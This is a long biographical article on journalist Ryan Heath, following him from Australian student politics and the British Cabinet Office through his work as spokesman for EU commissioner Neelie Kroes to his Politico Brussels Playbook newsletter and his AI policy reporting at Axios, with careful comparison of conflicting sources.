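# Ryan Heath: from European Commission spokesperson to Politico Europe and Axios

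## Early writing, the British civil service and the European Commission

Ryan Heath is an Australian-born journalist who covered European and world politics for Politico and technology for Axios, both American news companies. Before that, he was an official who wrote speeches and answered press questions for politicians in Brussels. His career is of interest mainly because he spoke for people who made technology policy and later reported on people like them.

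The European Commission is the EU's executive body and proposes EU laws. It is led by a president and a group of commissioners, each with a policy area. A proposal normally becomes law only once the European Parliament and the governments of the member states agree to it, which can take years. Officials in the Commission's spokespersons' service brief the press and speak for the commissioners. The service works closely with the Commission's leaders. In October 2009, President José Manuel Barroso chose its head, Johannes Laitenberger, to run his private office (European Commission, 2009).

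The Digital Agenda portfolio covered telecoms and internet policy. Neelie Kroes, a Dutch politician who had earlier taken on Microsoft as competition commissioner, held it as a Commission vice-president from February 2010. The European Commission's chart *Cabinet of Ms Neelie Kroes* lists audiovisual media, network security and internet governance among her staff's duties. "Digital Agenda" was also the name of a policy document that Kroes presented in May 2010. *Neelie Kroes Digital Agenda* (Horten, 2010) describes it as a plan for future initiatives with no legal force of its own. Its promises included broadband for every EU citizen by 2020, according to ITPro's *Europe has a single digital market*.

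### Australia and the first book

Most of the public detail about Heath's early life comes from one 2016 interview, the Disruptive Competition Project's *My Internet*, which he gave over Skype from that year's Republican convention. The interviewer discloses having become Heath's friend, and briefly his housemate, after covering Kroes's work in Brussels. According to an editor's note, Heath had also written for the site. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the site is owned by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American association of technology companies, and aims to promote "disruptive innovation" to policymakers. The interview is friendly, and the interviewer does not check Heath's recollections against anyone else's.

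Heath started university at 17, already with a Hotmail account, and went into student politics. He also worked for the republican movement, which wanted to end the monarchy's role in Australia. Through that work he travelled by train with Malcolm Turnbull, a fellow campaigner who was prime minister by the time of the interview. Turnbull had been an early backer of OzEmail, an internet provider that in 1996 became the first Australian technology stock on the NASDAQ. Heath remembers Turnbull telling him at the beginning of 1998 that the internet would drive the world's future, and calls himself a convert from then on.

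Heath began writing for national newspapers in 1999, according to the Pearson Institute's short online biography, *Ryan Heath*. The OECD's biography, also titled *Ryan Heath*, names one newspaper, the Sydney Morning Herald. *Life begins at 40; politics begins well before* (Wood, 2006) describes him as a former student politician and Australian Labor Party staffer.

His first book, "Please Just F* Off, It's Our Turn Now: Holding Baby Boomers to Account", was published by Pluto Press in Australia in 2006, when he was 25. He set out its case in a New Matilda article, *Sticking It To the Olds*, on 14 February that year. He argued that baby boomers run Australia because of their numbers and spending power, not their ability, while Australians in their twenties, thirties and even forties are stuck waiting their turn. He wrote that the people most likely to try something new end up on email lists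 and small websites, cut off from the mainstream, and that the country was drifting towards mediocrity. He expected the problem to get worse because the population over 65 would double by 2030.

The book's politics are not neatly left-wing, despite Heath's Labor past. He described his generation as pro-capitalist, libertarian about personal behaviour and sceptical of government, but also as "income rich and asset poor" because older owners had locked it out of the property market. He wanted politics to turn to "glue issues". The programme summary for his March 2006 appearance on ABC Radio National, copied by a blogger in *Intergenerational tensions* (2006), listed these as affordable housing, the environment and investment in children. *Policy* magazine's review (2006) compared the book's gist to Tony Blair's pamphlet on the Third Way, in which Blair also wanted to harness capitalism for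 social justice.

Reviewers disagreed about how much argument lay behind the book's attitude. Trunk, in *Great book; unprintable title*, admired it, especially the passages where Heath says that networks are replacing hierarchies because their members collaborate instead of competing. Wood was much less impressed. He thought Heath relied on personal examples and identified trends without proposing the policies that should follow from them, such as deregulating the media and labour markets, a criticism coloured by Wood's own preference for free markets. He singled out the housing chapter for praise. In it, Heath argues that existing owners push prices up by opposing new building near them while defending tax breaks for property investors. But Wood said the chapter overlooked the shortage of land that governments release for development.

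### The Cabinet Office

Heath expressed his impatience with bureaucracy in this book, most of which he wrote while he was a civil servant in London under Tony Blair's government. He took out a three-year loan to buy the laptop he wrote it on. He worked at the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the British government. Heath told the Disruptive Competition Project that the Cabinet Office sternly reprimanded him for forwarding the invitation to his book launch from his work email address and for mentioning his day job on his website. He says the episode started him thinking about how governments use the internet.

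Sources differ on what Heath did in the British civil service. The Pearson Institute describes him as a speechwriter. A notice of his later appointment at the public relations firm Edelman, published by the trade network PubAffairs, describes him as a media adviser to six ministers at the Cabinet Office and to an unnamed former Australian prime minister. Weber Shandwick's *Ryan Heath*, the most recent of the biographies, lists him as chief of staff to Tony Blair's chief technology officer. Others, such as the Aspen Security Forum's *Ryan Heath*, name the department but give no title.

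These versions could all be true, since one person can write speeches, handle the press and run a senior official's office over a few years in the same department. But in 2006 he was described only as a civil servant or a bureaucrat, and the most senior-sounding title comes from a biography written at least 18 years later. It is safe to say only that he worked at the Cabinet Office by early 2006 in a communications or support role. It is unclear from his biographies when he left.

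Sources also differ on how many books he has written. The Pearson Institute, the OECD and Concordia's *Ryan Heath* (2022) credit him with two, and Weber Shandwick with three. He may have published a third book after 2022, or Weber Shandwick may be counting more loosely. None of the four names any title except the one about baby boomers, so the number remains unsettled.

### Speaking for Neelie Kroes

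In Brussels, Heath first wrote speeches for Barroso and then became Kroes's spokesman. The biographies agree on that order but give no dates. He may well have joined the spokespersons' service in 2011, but the earliest firm date is 20 December 2012, when the European Commission (2012) issued a press release on broadband that listed his phone number and Twitter account. He was still her spokesman in March 2014. His time with Barroso must fall before December 2012, but nothing dates it more precisely.

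Much of the job was defending policies that were not yet law. Broadband policy was the easiest to defend, because the Commission had set a target and could report progress towards it. According to the December 2012 release, connections above 100 megabits per second were showing the first signs of taking off, but large differences remained between countries.

Roaming charges are the surcharges that mobile operators add when customers use their phones abroad. In June 2013, Heath announced the next round of cuts under the EU's 2012 Roaming Regulation. He told reporters that prices would fall on 1 July in seven retail and wholesale categories, according to EUobserver's *Mobile roaming charges to drop in July*. Kroes wanted to abolish the surcharges altogether. On 30 May 2013, she asked members of the European Parliament to help her do so before the 2014 elections, so that they could tell voters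 about it. Agence Europe's *Neelie Kroes wants roaming fees abolished by 2014* (2013) reported that Heath called the plan crucial for winning back the trust of citizens stuck in the economic crisis.

That August, Reuters reported that Kroes had dropped from her draft a cut in wholesale roaming prices, the rates operators charge each other. In a reply typical of his work as a spokesman, Heath said, "It has been our intention since 2010 to eliminate the premiums associated with ..." and added that the intention stood. The Next Web's *EU commissioner denies shelving proposals to cut the cost of data roaming* (2013) treated this as a denial, but the words it quoted restate the goal without mentioning the wholesale prices Reuters had reported on.

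He had more trouble with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic without blocking or slowing some of it for commercial reasons. Marsden (2013) recalled in *Promises on net neutrality and election of new Commission 2014-2019* that Kroes had promised to protect it when she sought confirmation in 2010. In January 2013 she wrote on her blog that consumers should also be free to buy more limited internet packages, perhaps at a lower price. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, accused her of giving in to the telecoms companies. Heath replied on Twitter that "anyone thinking @NeelieKroesEU would let herself be bullied into diff opinions" did not know her, as Baker (2013) reported in *EU Commissioner Kroes won't be bullied on net neutrality, says spokesman*. Four months later Kroes was asking the Parliament to guarantee net neutrality by law. The campaign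 group EDRi summed up her shifts in the title of *Neelie Kroes' up-and-down evolution in the Net Neutrality issue* (2013).

The harshest version of this criticism came from The Register's *So. Farewell then Steelie Neelie* (2014), a hostile comment piece that labelled Heath "Neelie's representative on Earth". It said that Kroes's officials had dismissed net neutrality legislation in background briefings a year before they began campaigning for it. Outsiders cannot check this, and the piece does not attribute the remarks to Heath. But the public record does show that Kroes moved from stressing consumer choice to proposing a ban on blocking and throttling. In a September 2013 letter to a Dutch campaigner, her deputy head of cabinet denied making disputed remarks about Heath and called talking to journalists "a critical part" of the campaign (European Commission, 2013).

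In September 2013 the Commission adopted the "Connected Continent" package, a single bill covering both causes, which it called its most ambitious telecoms plan in 26 years (European Commission, 2013). The package would end roaming charges, ban the blocking and degrading of content, coordinate the licensing of radio spectrum and make it easier to switch providers. A parliamentary committee backed it in March 2014, and the Commission then expected final agreement by the end of that year, according to the European Commission's *EP committee vote takes us one step closer to ending roaming charges* (2014).

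The package was still with the member states' governments in the Council when Kroes's term ended and a new Commission took office on 1 November 2014, as Broughton Micova (2014) noted in *The European Commission's new digital agenda duo*. Her successor, Andrus Ansip, was still calling for common net neutrality rules in a March 2015 speech that Advanced Television reported in *EC* (2015). When Kroes left, the roaming price cuts were law, but the end of roaming charges and the net neutrality rules were still proposals, and the broadband goal was still a target.

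### The UberPOP post

An episode from April 2014 shows how her office used the internet when it was in a hurry. Uber had launched UberPOP in Brussels that February. The service let private drivers without a taxi licence carry passengers for about a fifth less than a taxi fare, according to CIO's *Uber ride-sharing service hit by Brussels court ban* (2014). Taxi operators complained of unfair competition, and the Brussels commercial court agreed because the drivers had no taxi licences. It set a penalty of €10,000 for each violation. Uber did not appear in court, according to Tech.eu's *Brussels court bans Uber, imposes 10,000 euro fine for every violation* (2014).

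Kroes responded on her Commission blog. Her post, reproduced in IntoTheMinds' *Uber banned*, began "I am outraged at the decision today by a Brussels court to ban Uber". She asked what sort of legal system this was, said the ruling protected "a taxi cartel", and suggested calling Brigitte Grouwels, the Brussels mobility minister, the "anti-Mobility Minister". She also asked whether the police would now spy on people's phones, and encouraged readers to take the matter up with Grouwels on Twitter, according to The Next Web's *EU Commission VP Neelie Kroes is "outraged" by Uber ban in Belgium* (2014).

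The post appears to have been written quickly. Kroes wrote that the court had ruled "today", but Tech.eu and Agence Europe's *Confrontation with Neelie Kroes on car-sharing* (2014) both reported that the ruling came the week before. She also wrote that drivers would face the €10,000 fines. Tech.eu and CIO reported that the penalty fell on Uber, although the Financial Times, in an article that Euro2day republished as *€10,000 fines threat for Uber taxis in Brussels*, reported that drivers would pay too.

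Grouwels quickly hit back, saying that Kroes was apparently unaware of the rules in Brussels and Belgium and that it was "a bit rich" for a European commissioner to think the law did not need to be respected. She also blamed Kroes for putting the story on the front page of the Financial Times, as VRT NWS's *EU intervenes in Brussels Taxi app war* reported.

Two years later, Heath told the Disruptive Competition Project why the post had skipped the usual drafting. He said an article from the office would have carried "five different lawyers' fingerprints" and been milder. He considered the ruling dramatic and thought it needed a dramatic response. He referred to what "we" did, which does not establish who wrote the post. He also claimed that the post changed the whole conversation about Uber, taxis and regulation in Brussels.

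It got attention, and Grouwels's complaint about the front page is better evidence of that than Heath's own word. The claim that it changed more than that is hard to support. The Commission warmed to services like Uber over the next two years, but national authorities could ignore the guidance it issued in June 2016, according to Fortune (2016). In April 2018 the EU's highest court held that member states may prohibit and punish illegal transport services such as UberPOP without first notifying the Commission, as Fortune (2018) reported. The court treated Uber as a transport company, which was close to what Grouwels had been saying.

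Kroes joined Uber's public policy board in 2016, which caused a stir. By then Heath had worked at Edelman and was writing Politico's morning newsletter from Brussels.

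## Edelman and Politico: the Brussels Playbook and the global newsletters

### A short spell at Edelman

Between the Commission and Politico, Heath worked for Edelman, a public relations firm that also lobbies governments for its clients. Most short biographies of him leave this out. PubAffairs announced him as an "international Senior Advisor" in the firm's UK public affairs team in an undated notice. The best evidence of when he started is Powerbase's *Edelman*, a profile on a website about lobbying, which lists the firm's lobbyists by quarter. Heath is missing from the list for September to November 2014 but appears on the next one, which runs to February 2015. Kroes had left office at the start of November, so Heath probably joined Edelman that winter.

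His job was to advise clients, strengthen the firm's political and media work in London and Brussels, and develop a speechwriting service. He also had a large part in managing The Centre, Edelman's European forum in Brussels. Heath said in a statement that British businesses needed "a good deal from the European Union". He offered clients his experience inside both administrations, especially on digital policy. Former officials in Brussels commonly sell such knowledge soon after leaving office. Edelman declared that in early 2015 it had met British ministers on behalf of Diageo, Sainsbury's and the Task Force on Shale Gas, among others, but nothing connects Heath to any particular client.

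He can't have stayed at Edelman much longer than five months, because his first Politico newsletter came out on 21 April 2015. His name stays on Edelman's lists until November of that year, probably because they were out of date. The following quarter's list shrinks from 74 names to 35 and omits his. There is no other sign that he worked as a lobbyist and a political reporter at the same time.

Powerbase says Heath had earlier worked on Kevin Rudd's campaign to become prime minister of Australia. Rudd is presumably the former prime minister whom PubAffairs does not name. Sources also differ on Heath's job at the Cabinet Office, which Powerbase lists as policy officer.

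### The launch of Politico Europe

Politico had made its name in Washington with fast, detailed and often gossipy coverage of the people who run American politics. In September 2014 it formed a joint venture with the German publisher Axel Springer to do the same in Brussels. That December the partners bought European Voice, an established Brussels newspaper, and its sister events business in Paris. In a staff memo published by Poynter (2014), Politico's management called the paper "one of our would-be competitors". European Voice's owner, Shéhérazade Semsar-de Boisséson, became Politico's European managing director, and Matthew Kaminski came from the Wall Street Journal's editorial board to be executive editor.

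By mid-April 2015 the new outlet had hired 36 journalists, according to Press Gazette's *Politico expands European team with former Times and Reuters reporters* (2015). The website and the Brussels Playbook, a free morning email that Heath wrote, both launched on 21 April. A weekly printed paper followed two days later, and Adweek reported that about 30,000 copies would go to Brussels, Paris, London, Berlin and Frankfurt.

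Jon Worth, a blogger on EU politics who also trains officials in online communication, noted in November 2015 that Politico used European Voice's database as the main basis for its email newsletters. The newsletter therefore did not have to build its readership from nothing, which makes the early figures somewhat less surprising.

Heath's free Playbook email also helped Politico Europe sell subscriptions. In March 2016 the company earned 70% of its revenue from advertising and events and 30% from subscriptions, according to Digiday's *In a year, Politico Europe grows to a 45-person newsroom*. It wanted subscriptions to reach half of revenue within three years. An average subscription to its specialist policy coverage cost around €7,000 a year. The typical buyers were lobbyists, whose trade Heath had just left, and businesses with an interest in government policy. Digiday described the morning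 newsletters as an important way of winning those subscribers.

Organisations could also sponsor the Playbook, including ones it covered. The edition of 12 March 2018, the month Heath gave up the newsletter, was labelled "presented by EPP Group". The EPP Group, the European Parliament's centre-right bloc, was then its largest. Such sponsorship was part of Politico's business model and doesn't show that sponsors influenced what Heath wrote.

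### How the Playbook worked

Politico modelled the Brussels Playbook on its Washington Playbook, which Mike Allen had made required morning reading for American political insiders. Heath got up at 4:30 every morning to finish the day's edition, according to "Can Politico make Brussels sexy?", Gideon Lewis-Kraus's June 2015 Guardian profile of Politico Europe. The newsletter reached readers at around 7:00.

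Playbook was a deliberately plain email. Heath told the Disruptive Competition Project in 2016 that it was "pretty low-tech" because it had to work on every screen and convey information as quickly as possible. Kobie (2016), in *EurActiv's The Brief, POLITICO's Playbook and the impending Brussels bubble e-mail newsletter*, explained that the format suited busy readers, who could see from the short paragraphs and lack of images that they had time to skim it. Many items had no link, or had one only at the end, which suggested that Politico cared more about people reading the email than about traffic to its website. Kobie was writing for the public relations firm FleishmanHillard and ended by promoting the firm's own newsletter, but his description of the format matches Heath's.

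Kobie also pointed out that most of the Playbook's material was already freely available. Heath picked out what mattered and turned it into a short account of the day ahead. Kobie compared this to a pan-European television news service, which doesn't exist because there is too little money in it. Few people in Brussels could follow all of EU politics before breakfast, because it happens in many countries and languages at once.

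In a friendly interview, Heath estimated that he and his colleagues sought out roughly 80% of the content and that the rest came from tip-offs. His deputy on the newsletter, Harry Cooper, described the same mixture in an October 2016 talk summarised in CERiM's *Maastricht Monnet Lecture Series* (2016). The Playbook gathered news from national media across the EU, and Politico's reporters compared what the institutions said in Brussels with what those media were reporting. The reporters also used information sent privately by people with access to classified documents.

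According to the summary of Cooper's talk, policymakers used Politico to influence which ideas got onto the agenda. This is the main weakness of a newsletter that depends partly on tips, because a leak can be true and still serve the person who leaked it, and readers usually can't tell who that was. Heath had spent years giving reporters the Commission's version of events. That experience may have helped him recognise when a source was using him, though this would be hard to prove from the newsletter itself.

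Lewis-Kraus quoted an item from spring 2015 that shows the style. Its heading was "FINLAND – WELCOME TO THE LAND OF SOLUTIONS", which Heath explained was the official name of the new Finnish government's programme. "Take that, all you Lands of Problems!" he added. He wrote that many journalists had not digested the programme at the Finnish government's regular sauna briefing because they were camped outside a dinner between Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission president, and Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister. He assured people outside Brussels that the sauna briefing was a real tradition, and ended by offering everyone the full programme.

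The passage mentions the Greek debt crisis, the biggest European story of the moment, only to explain why reporters missed a sauna. Heath uses the joke to keep people reading until they reach the useful part, a government document that many of his competitors had not yet read. He also writes as if he and his readers all live in the same slightly absurd town.

To Lewis-Kraus, another item seemed to exist mainly for the pleasure of printing the name of Róża Gräfin von Thun und Hohenstein next to her role as leader of the "IMCO working group on the DSM". IMCO is the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection, and DSM stands for the digital single market, the policy area Heath had worked on under Kroes. The joke works only for readers who already know the abbreviations, and those were the readers Politico wanted.

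Readers signed up quickly. The Playbook had almost 40,000 recipients after about six weeks, according to the Guardian profile, and Digiday reported 50,000 European subscribers in March 2016. Both numbers appear to come from Politico, and neither measures how many people opened the email. The list has since grown to more than 150,000, according to Press Gazette's *Politico plans Playbook audio expansion despite newsroom cuts*, but most of that growth came under later authors.

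Heath also wrote longer articles. European Sources Online, a research database at Cardiff University, lists seven from 2015 and 2016. Their subjects include Viktor Orbán's dispute with campaign groups, a Slovenian referendum on same-sex marriage and the choice of António Guterres to lead the United Nations.

### Reception

The Guardian profile was mostly admiring of Heath but more guarded about whether Politico could succeed in Brussels. Lewis-Kraus wrote that Heath used "flirtatious, conspiratorial tones about serious, substantive things", and thought he had made the Washington format his own by embracing the newsletter's surrealism. He also saw the Playbook's commercial purpose, which was to make Politico the trusted paper of a community of expatriates. It could do this because it was written directly for Brussels, while other Politico reporters were writing partly for Washington or for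 Europe in general.

Worth published the most detailed criticism of Politico Europe five months later, after asking for opinions on Facebook and Twitter and receiving others by email in confidence. The people who responded liked the writing but most often complained that the articles were full of factual errors. Worth also thought the headlines oversold the stories. He said officials who made clear at public events that they were giving a personal view could find their remarks in Politico the next day as an exclusive. He expected them to start sending reporters to a spokesperson for "a bland official line", which would leave Politico with fewer sources and the public with less information.

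Worth said that Politico Europe leaned to the right, citing its coverage of the Greek bailout and of Portugal's new left-wing government. He also said that the staff's personal experiences had too much influence on what it covered, mentioning Brussels taxis and Uber. Heath had helped defend Uber in Brussels the year before, but Worth did not name him here and may have had other writers in mind.

Worth did name Heath when he praised the Playbook. He reported "general and widespread appreciation" of it and said nobody had expressed a negative view of it to him. His sample was not representative, since he heard from people who already followed him. But those people were ready to complain about Politico, which makes the lack of complaints about Heath more telling. One reader disagreed in the comments below the post, calling the newsletter's humour forced and Heath an attention-seeker.

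Worth disclosed that Politico had once paid him for an article and that he had friends on its staff. Kaminski replied on Twitter that Politico did correct its errors, and Worth accepted the point. Another Politico journalist accused Worth of a business vendetta, and Worth responded by publishing a list of his clients. The argument was about Politico as an outlet, and Worth does not mention Heath in his account of it.

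Jack Blanchard, who launched Politico's London Playbook in September 2017, also praised Heath's newsletter. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was "hugely popular in Brussels and across continental Europe" and that it was one of his two models. As a colleague, Blanchard had reason to be kind, but Politico's decision to repeat the format in London suggests that the company considered the Brussels newsletter a success. In 2017 and 2018, Politico Europe came first in an annual survey by the pollster ComRes and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, which asked EU experts to name the most influential publication on European affairs. The survey measured the standing of the whole outlet, not of Heath's newsletter alone.

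Heath was now reporting on the Commission, for which he had been a spokesman. This was an obvious worry, but it does not seem to have become a public controversy. Worth, who knew Brussels well and was looking for faults, did not raise it. Heath's past was also public knowledge, since the Disruptive Competition Project's interview discussed it at length and his professional biographies mention it. His articles about his old employer included "The EU's €26 million campaign to sell itself" in September 2015 and, a year later, one about how Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, had taken on Apple.

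His old job may still have affected his coverage. He may have gone easier on former colleagues, or known better than other reporters where to look. Nobody appears to have compared his coverage with theirs.

### Podcasts, the 2019 election and the "presidential" debate

In 2017 Heath also began hosting EU Confidential, Politico's weekly podcast on European politics. After two pilots, the first official episode featured Cecilia Malmström, the EU's trade commissioner, according to the episode list in Politico's *Brussels Playbook Podcast* (2017). The second featured Ángel Gurría, the head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research. Like the Playbook, the podcast mixed politics with lighter subjects. In a later episode, the journalist Frances Robinson talked about what Brexit had already ruined, including the British dating scene.

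In January 2018 the podcast became a daily show, Davos Confidential, for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Heath interviewed Werner Hoyer, the president of the European Investment Bank, and the final edition had interviews with the prime ministers of the Netherlands and Poland. Unlike the morning email, the podcast gave Heath half an hour or so with the kind of person he wrote about.

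He handed the Brussels Playbook to Florian Eder in March 2018, after almost three years. Eder was already writing Morgen Europa, another of Politico's morning newsletters, and had worked with Heath on an article about who in Brussels would control the Brexit negotiations. Some later biographies give a different date. Paydesk, a site for hiring freelance journalists, says Heath was writing the newsletter until 2019, and Concordia says he directed it until he left Brussels in the middle of that year. He may have kept some oversight as an editor, but Eder was its author.

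Heath then became political editor, responsible for shaping Politico's coverage of the May 2019 European Parliament election. On 29 April he moderated the Maastricht Debate with Rianne Letschert, the rector of Maastricht University. Chargros (2019), writing in a student magazine, called it the first official debate of the campaign. His OECD biography calls it "the first presidential debate of the 2019 EU election".

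The EU has no directly elected president. Before a European election, the main political families each name a lead candidate for president of the Commission, so that voters know who might run it if a party does well. After the election, the heads of the national governments propose a president and the Parliament votes on their choice. A debate between lead candidates therefore resembles an American presidential debate, but viewers can't vote for any of them as president. The governments don't have to propose a lead candidate either, and in 2019 they chose Ursula von der Leyen, who had not been one.

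Five candidates came to Maastricht: Frans Timmermans for the socialists, Guy Verhofstadt for the liberals, Bas Eickhout for the Greens, Violeta Tomić for the left and Jan Zahradil for the conservatives and reformists. Manfred Weber, the candidate of the centre-right European People's Party, stayed away, which weakened the event because his party was the largest in the Parliament. The five debated for 90 minutes in front of 500 young people. According to Maastricht University's *Looking back on The Maastricht Debate 2019* (2019), each candidate had 90 seconds to answer a question, and the online audience had reached 133,500 straight after the debate and 200,000 soon afterwards. Euronews (2019) reported that Timmermans won the audience vote with 43%.

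The answers were so short that much depended on the questions. In one of his, according to EUobserver, Heath asked Zahradil whether running an EU naval rescue mission without ships amounted to condemning migrants to drown in the Mediterranean. The blunt question made it hard for Zahradil to retreat into general remarks about border policy. In the square outside, where a crowd was watching on a big screen, a woman shouted "Migrants!" with some enthusiasm. She was playing a bingo game in which spectators crossed off phrases they expected to hear.

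The debate is easy to confuse with two others. The European Parliament held a larger one in Brussels on 15 May, with three television moderators, and at least 35 channels broadcast it, according to L24's *Presidential debate candidates make their pitch for becoming commission president* (2019). Heath's Prague Summit biography also mentions a "presidential debate" he moderated in 2017, but that one was between candidates for president of the Parliament, whom its members elect from among themselves.

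### Global newsletters from the United States

Heath left Brussels in mid-2019 to work for Politico in the United States, dividing his time between New York and Washington. He had spent closer to four years in Politico's European leadership than the five given in the OECD's biography. He wrote a UN Playbook and a Davos Playbook, which applied the Brussels formula to two other places where officials and business leaders gather. These newsletters covered a loose international circle whose members might meet only a few times a year, rather than one set of institutions.

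His main product became Global Translations, a newsletter and podcast on world affairs. The newsletter launched in late 2019 or 2020. A Politico memo published by Talking Biz News credits an editor who arrived in late 2019 with helping to launch it, and Heath's 2020 biography for the OECD lists it.

"Why Silicon Valley could become tomorrow's Detroit", an article from that year, is an example of his writing on technology policy after he stopped being a spokesperson. According to a summary by the Benton Institute, an American non-profit that follows communications policy, he wrote that dozens of cities had long wanted to compete with Silicon Valley and that this was starting to look possible in 2020. Before the pandemic, mid-sized cities in North America and Europe and major Asian centres had set up programmes to help new companies grow, but then struggled to keep talented people or attract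 venture capital. Covid-19 changed this by giving the spread of technology companies "a 10-year acceleration", in the words of Rana Sarkar, Canada's consul general in San Francisco.

Sarkar was well placed to see companies looking elsewhere, but he also represented a country that hoped to attract them. The comparison with Detroit, which declined after dominating the American car industry, was a strong claim to base on the first year of a pandemic. It has not held up well so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important technology companies of the following years, are both based in San Francisco. Heath's title did say "could", and the article was right that remote work had given other cities an opening, but its assumption that they would keep that opening after the emergency had less support.

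By early 2022 Heath was a senior editor and wrote Global Insider, a newsletter about the world's most powerful people and the decisions they make. On 21 March that year Ahmed (2022), in *Heath to take on new role as editorial director for global growth*, reported his promotion. He was to start new editorial projects, help expand Politico's community of readers interested in sustainability, and oversee its efforts to become a more global publication. He kept contributing to Global Insider. A biography that Concordia described as current in September 2022 still listed him as a senior editor, but it was probably out of date.

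His last post at Politico was editorial director of Politico Live, the company's events business, according to Talking Biz News. There he planned what to publish and whom to put on stage, instead of writing a newsletter before dawn. In 2023 he returned to full-time reporting, at Axios.

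## Axios, artificial intelligence and the move to Robin AI

Axios hired Heath as its global technology correspondent in the spring of 2023, and he probably started in April or the first days of May. Roush's notice of the appointment, *Axios hires Heath to cover global technology*, is undated. However, when Heath left in May 2024, Roush wrote in *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI* that he had been there for slightly more than a year. The earliest Axios article that the Benton Institute lists under his name deals with events of 4 May 2023.

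In that early article, "Tech industry keeps outracing the government", Heath contrasted two meetings held on the same day. The heads of the leading AI companies were at the White House, while the leaders of the Biden administration's antitrust campaign against big tech companies met a few blocks away to take stock. Heath concluded that the industry had so far stayed well ahead of its would-be regulators in both antitrust and AI, although it was still early for AI. He knew the regulators' side from his time as the Commission's digital spokesperson.

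### From Login to AI+

Axios writes its newsletters in a house format, "Smart Brevity", which breaks each story into bullet points under stock labels such as "Why it matters" and "Yes, but". Ina Fried wrote Login, its daily technology newsletter. Her first issue, on 13 March 2017, included an interview with Bill Gates about Microsoft's work on AI. Heath joined her on Login almost as soon as he arrived at Axios. On 17 May 2023, Fried reminded readers of Axios' *Login* (2023) that their replies went "straight to both Ryan and me".

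One of the two usually opened the newsletter with a greeting, and the stories came from across the newsroom. A greeting from Heath therefore suggests that he was looking after that day's edition, not that he had reported its main story. In Axios' *AI+* of 16 January 2024, for example, his greeting comes before a long article by Alison Snyder about making AI models forget parts of their training data.

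On Friday 14 July 2023 Fried announced in Axios' *Login* (2023) that the newsletter would become Axios AI+ the following Monday. She promised an interview series called Human Intelligence, reviews of new AI products, and features on the conflicts between AI, politics and business. She would also keep covering social media, new gadgets and the power of the big technology companies, so the change was partly one of emphasis. In the same issue, Fried admitted that Login had "spilled a lot of ink" on 5G, which had yet to change much, and that Gates had used the first issue to promote virtual reality too.

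Weber Shandwick credits Heath with creating AI+, but "co-author" is the safer description. Axios' author page for Heath uses that term, and when he left, Heath himself claimed only to have helped build the newsletter. AI+ grew out of a newsletter that Fried had run for six years. Her announcement of the change named Heath once, near the end, as the colleague who would join her in helping readers "navigate the Next Big Thing". He may have argued for the change, which came roughly two months after he arrived. *Heath Takes PR Job at Robin AI* (O'Dwyer's, 2024) similarly overstates his role at Politico Europe by calling him a co-founder, though Politico and Axel Springer set it up before he worked there.

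### AI regulation in Washington and in the polls

The edition of 17 May 2023 led with a report by Heath and Ashley Gold on a Senate hearing the day before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked senators for a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. He also wanted companies to test potentially dangerous models before release, and independent auditors to check them. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred to define the riskiest uses of AI and leave them to existing agencies. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, wanted safety tests like the clinical trials for new drugs. All three thought the world needed international bodies to set standards, and Altman suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

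Heath and Gold wrote that the industry's leaders were "practically begging the government to regulate them" and might still not get what they wanted. They thought AI was more likely to cause harm in the near term than Congress was to pass laws preventing it, and pointed to Congress's failure to pass a national privacy law that even many companies supported in principle. They also reported fears within the industry that regulation would lock in the lead of the companies already in front, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which could give those companies a self-interested reason to ask for rules. That objection matters a great deal for Altman's licensing plan, since large companies can afford to apply for a licence more easily than small ones.

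Their doubts about Congress seem to have been justified. In a later Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent.

The public had seemed much less concerned in 2023. On 7 November 2023, Axios published *Poll: AI regulation is not a priority for Americans*, which the Benton Institute credits to Heath. The polling company Morning Consult had surveyed 2,203 American adults online for Axios at the end of October. Regulating AI ranked 11th out of 15 priorities, below avoiding a government shutdown, health care, immigration and the war between Israel and Hamas. Heath concluded that Congress might put off decisions until after the 2024 election.

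The headline made support for AI regulation look weaker than the poll found. In the same poll, 27% called regulation a top priority and another 33% called it important but less pressing, so 60% thought it mattered. 78% also wanted political advertisers to disclose how they had used AI. Respondents could want AI regulation and still consider keeping the government open more urgent. The Fox News poll asked how urgent AI was without ranking it against other problems, so opinion may have changed less than the two results suggest.

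Heath also reported that opinions differed widely by gender and chatbot use. Among women, 44% said it wasn't possible to regulate AI, compared with 23% of men, and 53% would not let their children use it at all, compared with 26% of men. Only 12% of people who had never used a chatbot thought AI could improve their lives, compared with 60% of frequent users. Jordan Marlatt of Morning Consult, the only person Heath quoted, said that frequent users were the most likely both to see benefits and to want regulation. He thought AI was "still very much in people's imaginations". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the AI companies were worried that the public disliked AI and despised data centers.

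### The United Nations resolution

On 13 December 2023 Heath returned to diplomacy, his old subject at Politico, with an Axios *Scoop* (2023). Axios had obtained a draft resolution on AI that the United States circulated at the United Nations that day. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said she wanted the support of all 193 member countries, a goal she called "crazily ambitious". The draft condemned uses of AI that undermine peace or human rights. It also called on governments to promote AI for purposes such as ending hunger and providing clean energy, and encouraged rich countries and companies to fund AI development in poorer countries.

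In Heath's account, this was news because rich governments had so far discussed AI in smaller groups and avoided the deeply divided UN. American diplomats told him they had chosen the General Assembly over the Security Council to involve countries beyond the major powers. Thomas-Greenfield also said her staff were using AI to find wording that authoritarian governments had slipped into UN proposals, a job that otherwise kept dozens of people reading all night.

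She is the only person Heath quoted by name, and the article depends heavily on her account. He balanced it by noting that China had not yet agreed and that, the same week, the United States had been in a tiny minority when the Assembly voted for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza. But he wrote that governments "would be bound" to support certain ways of governing AI, which was misleading because General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, as another Axios *Scoop* (2024) made clear the following March.

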